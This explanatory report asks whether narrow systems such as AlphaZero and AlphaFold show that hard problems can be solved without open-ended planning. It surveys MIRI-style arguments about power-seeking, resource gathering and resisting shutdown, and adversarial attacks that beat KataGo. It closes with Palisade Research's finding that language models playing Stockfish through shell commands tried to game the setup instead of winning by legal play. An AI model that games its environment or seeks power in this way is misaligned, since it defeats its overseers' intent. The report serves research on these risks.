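# Do AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Other Narrow AI Systems Show That Hard Problems Can Be Solved Without Open-Ended Planning?

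## The claim that hard problems need open-ended planning

Narrow AI systems are programs built for one kind of problem, unlike the general models behind chatbots. Several from Google DeepMind have solved problems that specialists found very hard. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof finds mathematical proofs that a computer can check. AlphaZero chooses only among moves, AlphaFold among structures, and AlphaProof among proof steps.

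Some writers on AI risk hold that solving hard problems requires searching through plans for acting on the world, and that a strong enough search will find plans that include gathering resources, deceiving people or resisting shutdown. On this view, the danger comes with the problem-solving ability, whatever the builders intend. Critics offer narrow systems such as AlphaFold and AlphaZero as counterexamples. They argue that if AlphaFold predicted protein structures without considering any plan of action, perhaps AI could cure diseases in the same way.

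The claim about planning is part of a wider argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. Many of its defenders work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

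### Training, search and permitted actions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs fall short of a target, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall. They repeat this step, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the finished network's method by hand. MIRI's *The Problem* describes such systems as "grown" and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a reward, which is a number for how well things went. Training then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

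Search means generating candidate answers and comparing them. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates search by comparing two tic-tac-toe programs. One works through the possible moves and replies, assuming that each side always picks its best option, and plays the move that comes out best. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. The two play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly while the one using the table loses. Systems can therefore behave identically in familiar conditions even when they arrive at their answers in very different ways.

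A system's action space is the set of outputs it can choose among. For a chess program, these are the legal moves. The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* notes that protesting an opponent's illegal move and seeking out extra games in order to win more often both fall outside this space. The designers of a narrow system fix both its action space and its measure of success. A general agent is a broadly trained AI model that works in steps and can use tools such as a computer, the internet or copies of itself, so it is very hard to list everything it can bring about.

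Open-ended plan search means searching for courses of action in the real world without a fixed list of permitted kinds of step. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* gives the example of an assistant told to get a great television at a great price. It might compare shops, haggle, wait for a sale, or do something its owner never thought of, and people may want it for those unexpected ideas.

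Other problems are less likely to produce surprises. A problem is formalizable if it can be stated so that the possible answers are clearly defined and a computer can score or check each one. The evaluator is the program, rule or data set that does the scoring. It can fail to measure what its designers wanted, and a system that scores well in a way they did not intend is said to be specification gaming.

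An instrumental strategy is a step that helps with many different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI with no survival instinct would still have reason to survive, since its goals probably won't be achieved otherwise. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for many different goals. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI prefers "strategies" to Bostrom's "goals", to make clear that they are only means.

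### From search to dangerous plans

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held a series of typed conversations about how hard it will be to make AI safe. Early on, Ngo suggested that AIs might come to understand the world far better than humans do while being much less "agentic" (less given to pursuing goals through action). Yudkowsky replied that he would be very surprised to learn that solving the problems he had in mind was not about "searching for states that get fed into a result function", with a second function to score the results.

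Let X be the action space, R a function that maps an output x to its result, and S a function that scores results. The problem is to find an x in X for which S(R(x)) is high. In chess, x is a move, R(x) is the course the game takes afterwards, and S gives the value of a win, draw or loss. For curing cancer, x might be a long series of experiments, purchases and messages, R(x) the state of the world some years later, and S a count of patients free of tumors. The two problems have the same form but very different action spaces, and much of the later disagreement is about whether the shared form or the difference in X matters more.

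Yudkowsky stresses what different tasks have in common, using driving as an analogy. Any ordinary method of training a system to drive red cars very well also produces a system that can drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He argues that people who don't see what two abilities share will imagine they can have one without the other. Ngo replies that ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind several human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agrees, and gives the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

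Yudkowsky also placed the danger in the search itself, not in any motive behind it. His example was a mindless, malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If outputs that kill its builders lead to more paperclips, it emits those. Ngo asked about a planner that only writes its plans down, or one that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that the hypothetical planner might be somewhat safer, but said that feeding it the actual situation would be enough to make it dangerous again. Ngo still saw a difference between reasoning about how a goal could be achieved and choosing one's own outputs to achieve it.

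Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) restates the argument as a lightly fictionalized conversation between Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail. Most of those that might succeed, he says, involve acquiring resources and "consequentialism", which here means selecting actions for the outcomes they produce. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. Specifying everything that humans would mind losing along the way takes far more information than specifying "do what brings about the outcome".

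No agent appears in this list. Wentworth's character illustrates this with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Even if its builders made it honest and easy to inspect, when they ask it for a plan to cure cancer, its answer comes from the same list. They can read each plan before acting on it, but they would have to recognize the harmful ones, and they might have to read an immense number before finding one that is both effective and harmless.

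Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about how much the rarity of good plans matters. One calculated that picking out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of information and a one-in-ten-billion plan about 33, and thought machine learning could supply those bits by training a network to imitate human judgments of plans and then optimizing plans for the network's ratings. Another objected that if judging a plan takes ten hours, judging a hundred million to find one good one would take roughly 100,000 years. The first commenter replied that people can rank bad plans against one another, so training can begin before a good one is found.

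Nate Soares of MIRI added a reason to expect working plans to contain reasoning systems. A complete plan for a biological research program would have to specify what to do after every possible result of each experiment, including all the follow-up experiments. That tree soon becomes too big to write down. Reasoners, he wrote, are a way of compressing plans. The instruction "do some science and digest the actual results" replaces the whole tree. An oracle might recommend running such a reasoner, or it might ask for a live feed of observations and issue one step at a time. Its users would then have to make a real-time planner safe. Soares was not sure that this applies to cancer, which he thought a vast amount of fast trial and error might plausibly cure.

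Bensinger's version, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), starts with a plan sampled at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that executing it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological aim, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software). He argues that executing the plan would very probably kill everyone, because succeeding at something so hard usually means acquiring knowledge and technology that suffice for many other dangerous things. The plan is also likelier to work if it includes steps to gather as many resources as possible and eliminate threats. Humans are both a resource and a threat, because their bodies, food, water and air are usable matter and they could build a rival AI.

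This claim is about plans, so applying it to trained systems requires a further premise. Bensinger's premise is that current machine learning is on track to produce things that, in the relevant ways, resemble randomly sampled plans more than the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. He adds in a note that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation, and the researcher Alex Turner is among those who object to this way of reasoning. The argument depends heavily on the premise, because a real system's action space or training history could rule out most of the plans in the imagined collection.

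AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. Bensinger calls it a very impressive reasoner, but its hypotheses are sequences of Go board states, whereas science requires reasoning about sequences of states of the physical universe. A Go position consists of 361 points, each empty, black or white, and a computer can represent all of it. The physical world is not only larger but impossible to simulate in full detail, so a reasoner has to choose a level of detail for each question and decide which aspects of the world to leave out. AlphaGo can keep its calculations on relevant moves with rules of thumb that apply only to Go, but a general scientist needs rules that carry over between very different subjects. In his later essay, Bensinger connects this to planning by arguing that if a system has to be strategic about the events inside its own computation,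 keeping it from being strategic about events outside becomes much harder.

### Strict, threshold and practical versions

These writers defend several versions of the claim, and AlphaFold could refute one version without affecting another. None of them uses the division below, which is this report's own.

The strict version of the claim is that nothing can solve any hard problem without open-ended plan search. A single sound counterexample would refute it, and it is difficult to find anyone who holds it. Yudkowsky corrected Ngo for attributing something like it to him: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He readily agreed that existing systems beat humans at quite a few tasks without searching generally enough even to attempt a world takeover, and he thought the same might be possible for more of theorem proving. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*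 likewise describes hypothetical AIs that are capable enough to help with some valuable research but weak and narrow enough to be safe. Raemon's dialogue comes closest to the strict version, but only because Wentworth's character speaks of doing "something hard" without saying how hard, which leaves the reasoning open to problems easier than moon bases and cancer.

The threshold version of the claim is that open-ended plan search becomes unavoidable beyond some level of difficulty or involvement with the world. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argue for something close to this in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). By "hard tasks" they mean tasks in which only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of actions succeed, people can specify the task only by its outcome, and the obstacles that arise are new and varied. They say they do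 not mean whatever humans find difficult. Their examples of the scale include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

According to this argument, there could be arbitrarily many obstacles, so no system can have a prepared response to each, and preparing for even a large share of them would take a huge amount of computation. The system must therefore work out responses as it goes. All good responses still lead to the desired outcome, and that is the only thing they share, so a system that reliably finds them is at least approximately selecting its actions by outcome. Gillen and Barnett call this a necessary consequence of being able to do hard tasks, but allow that such a system may also obey constraints. *The Problem* similarly describes goal-oriented behavior as "very close to necessary" for complex work over long periods. If the claim applies only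 above some threshold of difficulty, a counterexample has to lie above that threshold, wherever it is.

The practical version of the claim is that narrow solutions to the hardest useful problems may be possible, but the first systems to solve them will be general planners. Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his concern is about "what happens first" and not about what can be done in principle. He explained that a difficult problem contains many subproblems, and that training is likely to find one set of general patterns that works for all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. Bensinger, who states this version most directly, suspects that someone could in principle build a narrow system that performs open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating room, or one that matches skilled humans across all the work of a single hard science. But he very strongly expects that, in practice,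 general reasoners will do these things first. He cites evolution as a precedent, since human brains can do astrophysics although no ancestor ever gained anything from it. A narrow success counts against the practical version only if it comes before general systems could do the same job.

### Ngo's list

Ngo's response to the Raemon dialogue was to ask what happens to it when "cure cancer" gives way to some other task. He proposed nine, in this order:

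- beating a grandmaster at chess
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was open when he wrote
- founding a company worth a billion dollars
- curing cancer
- founding a company worth ten trillion dollars
- taking over the United States
- solving the alignment problem, which is to say, making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend
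- taking over the galaxy

The argument's wording applies equally well to all nine tasks. Yet the argument plainly fails for chess, since chess programs exist and have harmed nobody. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it holds for the galaxy. That left the five tasks in between, including curing cancer, and he asked why training for that would produce dangerous agents when training for chess does not. Curing cancer demands a great deal of agency from humans. But he pointed out that human brains are poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, so less agentic systems might beat people at cancer research as they have at chess.

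One reader suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is tricky but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is tricky and deeply entangled with the world. The reply was that this does not establish where danger begins, or why it should not begin with tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. Another reader emphasized what the designers can specify. For a chess program, they can describe its whole world and state its goal exactly within that world. A general system that knows about the opponent as well as the board might win by interfering with the opponent. Ngo answered that a highly capable, highly agentic AI is likely to misbehave on almost any task, so its misbehavior reveals little about the tasks. He wanted to know how agentic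 the *first* AI able to do each task would be, which bears directly on the practical version of the question.

Yudkowsky had already given part of an answer in 2021, when Ngo asked what separates human-level chess players from human-level colonizers of galaxies. He said there was no very simple reply, but one aspect was generality across domains, which comes from the ability to learn new ones. In the same conversations, he gave reasons why science is more worrying than pure mathematics. Humans have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is itself planning, because it means looking for a setup whose consequences will tell two hypotheses apart. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would lack that last feature, and he considered this more dangerous than mathematics but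 perhaps less dangerous than active science. So even on his account, involvement with the world comes in degrees, though he doubted that the milder degrees would be enough for what he thinks humanity needs from AI.

### What a counterexample has to show

A narrow system counts against any version of the claim only if the problem it solves is hard by an independent standard. Otherwise, a defender can call any problem easy once a narrow system has solved it, and a critic can call a problem hard because solving it looks impressive. One possible standard is a long record of failed attempts by experts, but human failure may reflect the oddities of human brains, as Ngo's remark about chess implies. Another is the number of candidate answers relative to correct ones, but a huge number of candidates is no obstacle when a simple rule eliminates nearly all of them. Gillen and Barnett's definition doesn't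 depend on human performance, but it makes novelty and variety of obstacles part of what counts as hard, and they derive the need for planning from those same features.

The system must also have done no open-ended plan search, either in training or in use. Whether it meets this condition depends on what it searched through. AlphaZero searches, and so does the chess engine Stockfish. *The Problem* presents Stockfish as a clear case of goal-oriented behavior because it holds to its aim and adapts to every obstacle. Soares makes the same point in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, arguing that winning however the opponent moves is the same thing as reliably steering the board toward checkmate. Stockfish can be goal-oriented in this sense while considering only legal chess moves. A system with no visible search might still contain one in its weights, where it would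 be hard to find.

The final requirement is that people or evolution did not do the open-ended search beforehand. The tic-tac-toe table does no searching, but whoever filled it in had to work out the moves. Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat, which may catch a mouse without running through imagined plans. Much of what its brain does may be looking up stored patterns. Those patterns all help catch the mouse because evolution and the cat's own past successes and failures selected them for that result. Bensinger similarly notes that the programmer, the training process or the AI itself might solve the various problems involved in reasoning about the physical world.

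Applied strictly, this last test would disqualify everything, since engineers with their own plans built every AI system and evolution produced the engineers. People did part of the work of solving the problem when they chose the action space, the evaluator and the training data. The test must therefore depend on how large that part was and whether it required open-ended planning.

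## AlphaZero: search within the rules of a board game

AlphaZero's designers gave it little more than the rules of a game and a way to score the result. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it as the successor to two Go programs. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 a year later. AlphaGo Zero then learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board.

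### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position s and outputs (p, v) = f(s), where p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In chess, the input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that show where each type of piece stands now and where it stood in the seven previous positions, along with whose turn it is, castling rights, repetitions and move counts. The list p covers 4,672 possible moves, each coded as a starting square and a way to move the piece from it. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

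The network could play on its own by always choosing its most probable move, but AlphaZero uses it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations because the game is far too large to explore completely. The current position is the root of the tree, and each legal move is a branch leading to another position. A simulation starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the value back up the path, updating the running average for each move.

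At every branching point, the program has to decide which move to follow. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write out the rule, which is to take the move with the highest value of

Q + P × C × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and P is the network's probability for it. Earlier simulations tried this move n times and all moves from the same position N times in total. C is a weight that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second favors moves with a high P that the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

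Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, so √N is 4 and C × √N is about 5. In this example, values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | Tries (n) | Average value (Q) | Network's probability (P) | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5 × 0.50 / 11 = 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5 × 0.30 / 6 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
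| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.20 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

The program follows move C, even though it has the lowest average, because a single try is weak evidence of its value. If the new position is worth only 0.20, C's average falls to 0.30 and its total to about 0.64, and the next simulation follows A. Over hundreds of simulations, most visits go to the moves that keep scoring well, and in a match AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

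### Learning from its own games

The network starts with random weights, so the first games are random too. In training, AlphaZero plays both sides and runs 800 simulations before every move. The visit counts at the root give a second list of move probabilities, π. This list is usually better than the network's own list p, because the search has looked at what happens after each move. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

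l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the game's result badly. The second is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the network to predict how the search will divide its visits among the moves. If the network gave move A a probability of 0.50 and the search spent 75% of its visits on A, training pushes that probability up toward 0.75. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network a better target.

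Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions per step, and used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips just to generate the training games. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. According to the 2017 paper, the chess run produced 44 million games.

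AlphaZero's main chess opponent was the version of the engine Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

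Two details limit these results. The version of AlphaGo Zero that lost had trained for 700,000 steps, whereas the final version trained for 3.1 million. The chess programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, so it is hard to say what a fair match would be. But some earlier objections to the comparison no longer apply. The main match against Stockfish in the 2017 paper lasted only 100 games, at a fixed one minute per move, whereas the 2018 matches used tournament time limits. In those matches, AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings.

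### Chess and Go programs today

AlphaZero is no longer the strongest chess program. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, and Stockfish has since added a small neural network to its own, very different search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their computer-chess Elo ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended that month, its twelfth season title in a row. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41.

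The two designs have partly merged. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored with a Leela network. Human players are far behind, and the release notes for version 18 describe Stockfish as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

A Go match in July 2026 gave a rough measure of the gap between the best human players and the best programs. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo, a leading open-source program that uses AlphaZero's methods. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two. But he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate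 during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organizers gave him these advantages because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

### Planning that stops at the edge of the board

AlphaZero literally plans. It generates sequences of actions, estimates where each leads and picks its next action based on those estimates. This is the structure that Yudkowsky described to Ngo, with the legal moves as the action space X. So AlphaZero is a bad example of a system that solved a hard problem without planning.

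AlphaZero's play also contains something very like instrumental strategies. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's own account of the program, quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who describes pieces that "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power." It also says that AlphaZero maximizes the activity and mobility of its own pieces and minimizes those of its opponent's. Mobility helps with almost anything a player might want to do, whether attacking the king, defending a weak pawn or forcing a draw. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its games, and restricting the other side's pieces turned out to help.

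Material, the total value of a player's pieces, is the closest thing in chess to wealth. AlphaZero readily gives it up early in a game for an advantage that appears much later. A system that valued pieces for their own sake would not do this so easily, so the sacrifices suggest that material is only a means to winning. This evidence comes from strong players' descriptions of AlphaZero's style and does not show what the network computes. Still, it fits Bostrom's argument well, because training on the final result alone produced a tendency to gain freedom of action and take it away from an opponent.

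AlphaZero's search is confined to the board. The network's input includes nothing about the opponent's identity, the computer or the electricity supply, and each of its 4,672 outputs corresponds to moving a piece. The simulator that builds the tree contains only the rules of the game. Even if unplugging Stockfish would have won a match, AlphaZero could not have represented that plan, let alone chosen it.

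AlphaZero would benefit from more computing power, for example. The 2017 paper found that its play improved faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. An agent acting in the world would therefore have a reason to get more processors, but no move available to AlphaZero changes the time limit set by the experimenters. They also programmed it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, and its search could not override that rule.

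A legal move can also have effects outside the game, such as upsetting a human opponent or tempting them to play too fast. AlphaZero cannot plan for these effects either, because its simulator contains only positions and it learned by playing against itself. Both the model it searches with and the list of permitted moves therefore limit what it can plan.

### MuZero and learned rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues largely removed the first of these limits. AlphaZero's search uses the supplied rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves there and recognize when the game is over. Their system, MuZero, replaces the rules in all three tasks with a model it learns from experience.

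MuZero turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second function takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search then runs through hidden states instead of board positions. Training only requires hidden states to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so they can leave out anything irrelevant to those predictions and don't have to correspond to real positions.

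Searching with a learned model worked about as well as searching with the known rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network evaluating each position. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of 10 seconds per move, although it had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second. MuZero also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games, without being given a simulator to search with. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

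MuZero still depends on its designers for a game environment that supplies the observations, the score and the legal moves in the current position, though not the legal moves in the imagined positions further down the search tree. Its action space is as fixed as AlphaZero's, so planning with a learned model did not by itself lead to open-ended plan search.

The change weakens one of the safeguards. AlphaZero's simulator contains only the rules of the game, however long AlphaZero trains, whereas MuZero's model can pick up any regularity in its observations that helps predict reward. In self-play at chess, those regularities are all about chess. A similar system trained on the physical world, which MuZero's developers hope their method will help make possible, would learn about whatever parts of the world affected its score.

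### Chess without explicit search

If planning is what makes AI dangerous, a program that plays chess well without searching might seem a better counterexample than AlphaZero. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built one at DeepMind and described it in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

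The largest version reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It cannot have memorized its answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with and without search during play, and tested them all on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
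|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position values only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| DeepMind's transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, position values only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2,935 | 100% |

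The programs differ in size and training, so it is most useful to compare versions of the same program. Without search, AlphaZero loses about 480 to 690 rating points, and Leela loses 440 even when it uses its better network output. Search clearly matters at the top level, but the programs keep much of their strength without it, and newer networks may keep more. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network called BT4 as grandmaster-level on its move probabilities alone, though it won its five out of five games in that paper against a player rated only slightly above 2,100.

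Most of the planning behind DeepMind's transformer took place before the program played a game. Generating its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of continuous Stockfish search. Leela's networks also learned from tree search, through self-play. These networks resemble the tic-tac-toe table, whose author had to work out the moves in advance, but they can also handle positions that nobody worked out. A network that can recognize some long-range facts about a position may not need to calculate them. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only move that reaches a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can never break, and correctly rating the position as a draw.

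Some planning may also happen inside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela's move-choosing network with the tree search switched off, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. In one experiment, they replaced the network's internal activity at a single square with its activity from a different position, to see how much the chosen move depended on that square. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves in the best line would land. In another experiment, they cut a single connection that carried information between squares, and the network's preference for the right move dropped sharply.

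This is causal evidence that the network uses information about future moves to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not identify the exact algorithm, and they tested only one line of play, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that it does, and traced information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the results varied widely by position.

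Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela's network solves partway through its computation but gets wrong in its final answer, and argues that learned preferences about what good moves look like override the look-ahead in these cases. The network therefore seems to combine look-ahead with habit, somewhat as human players do.

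Removing explicit search does not reliably remove planning, and can instead move it into the training data or into the weights, where it is harder to inspect. Whether a system's plans are dangerous seems to depend more on its action space than on whether it uses explicit search. Leela's network outputs a legal chess move whatever it computes internally, and the search-based programs were just as confined.

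### What "superhuman" means for a Go program

The Go programs also had a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program won without playing Go well. Its best-known method is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring while KataGo fails to respond. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided and won consistently.

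KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding hand-written examples of such positions to its training. A year later, the researchers attacked the improved program again. *Positional adversarial training* reports that a new version of the ring attack still worked, as did an unrelated "gift" attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no clear reason. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo running 512 simulations per move.

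*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests this defense and two others. One of the others alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another new attack still beat the resulting program in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096. The last defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the flaw lay in the network's design. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that this program was about as strong as the best professionals, but the program still lost to the ring attack. *Beyond the Board* suggests that the cause may lie in self-play or the game itself.

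Self-play is a plausible cause of this weakness. A program that learns from its own games rarely sees positions it would avoid, and its search uses the same network to judge both sides' moves. If the network misjudges a ring of stones, the program may treat a losing line as safe until it searches deep enough to find the capture. That would explain why eight times as many simulations helped so much against one of the attacks.

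"Superhuman" here describes average results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. A superhuman program can still lose to some strategies and make mistakes a competent amateur would notice. This matters for the argument about planning because Soares treats winning however the opponent moves as the mark of a system that reliably steers toward its goal. KataGo selects its moves by their expected outcome and still loses to some opponents. Defenders of the threshold version could reply that hard real-world tasks keep producing unfamiliar obstacles, and that a system needs broader abilities than KataGo's to deal with them. Critics can reply that searching by outcome evidently does not guarantee formidable competence everywhere, even within the one domain a system was built for.

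### AlphaZero as a counterexample

Whether board games count as hard problems depends on the standard. Chess and Go occupied AI researchers for decades, and both have too many possible games to check them all. They partly fit Gillen and Barnett's definition of a hard task, since only a tiny share of move sequences beats a strong opponent, the goal is simply an outcome, and every game brings new problems. But those problems are all of one kind, and solving them requires nothing beyond the rules and almost no interaction with the world.

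AlphaZero did no open-ended plan search in training or in play. It searched intensively, but every candidate it considered was a sequence of legal moves. MuZero also did no open-ended plan search, at least in board games.

People did not do the open-ended planning for AlphaZero beforehand either. DeepMind's engineers chose the network, the search procedure and the amount of training, but they supplied no openings, strategies or human games. DeepMind's transformer depended more on earlier human work, since it learned from Stockfish, an engine that people had spent years refining. For both systems, the inventors of chess had already stated the problem by specifying every permitted action and exactly who wins, and nobody has anything comparable for curing cancer.

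AlphaZero therefore refutes the strict version, provided that chess and Go count as hard problems. Few people would object to dropping that version, since Yudkowsky had already conceded such cases and Ngo put chess first on his list of tasks. AlphaZero doesn't refute the threshold version, but it makes a threshold based on depth of planning alone hard to defend, because it plans at a superhuman level without ever considering an action off the board.

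The order of events in chess also favors narrow systems. AlphaZero mastered the game in 2017, and as late as April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition strength by reasoning in words. However, Bensinger's prediction that general reasoners will come first is about open-heart surgery and whole sciences, which don't have a fixed set of rules as chess does.

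## Games whose permitted actions reach beyond the board

AlphaZero could act only on the board. In early 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, removed that limit for a group of general language models. The models had to beat Stockfish at chess, and they entered their moves by typing commands into the computer that ran the game. These commands could do far more than move pieces, though the rules of chess stayed the same.

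### Language models against Stockfish

TIME reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between January 10 and February 13. Stockfish was much stronger than any of them. The models always played Black, according to Fortune (2025), and wrote their reasoning in a text box that the researchers could read.

OpenAI's o1-preview attempted specification gaming in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 attempted it in 11% and never succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted it only after receiving hints, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview made no attempt without hints. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini never attempted it.

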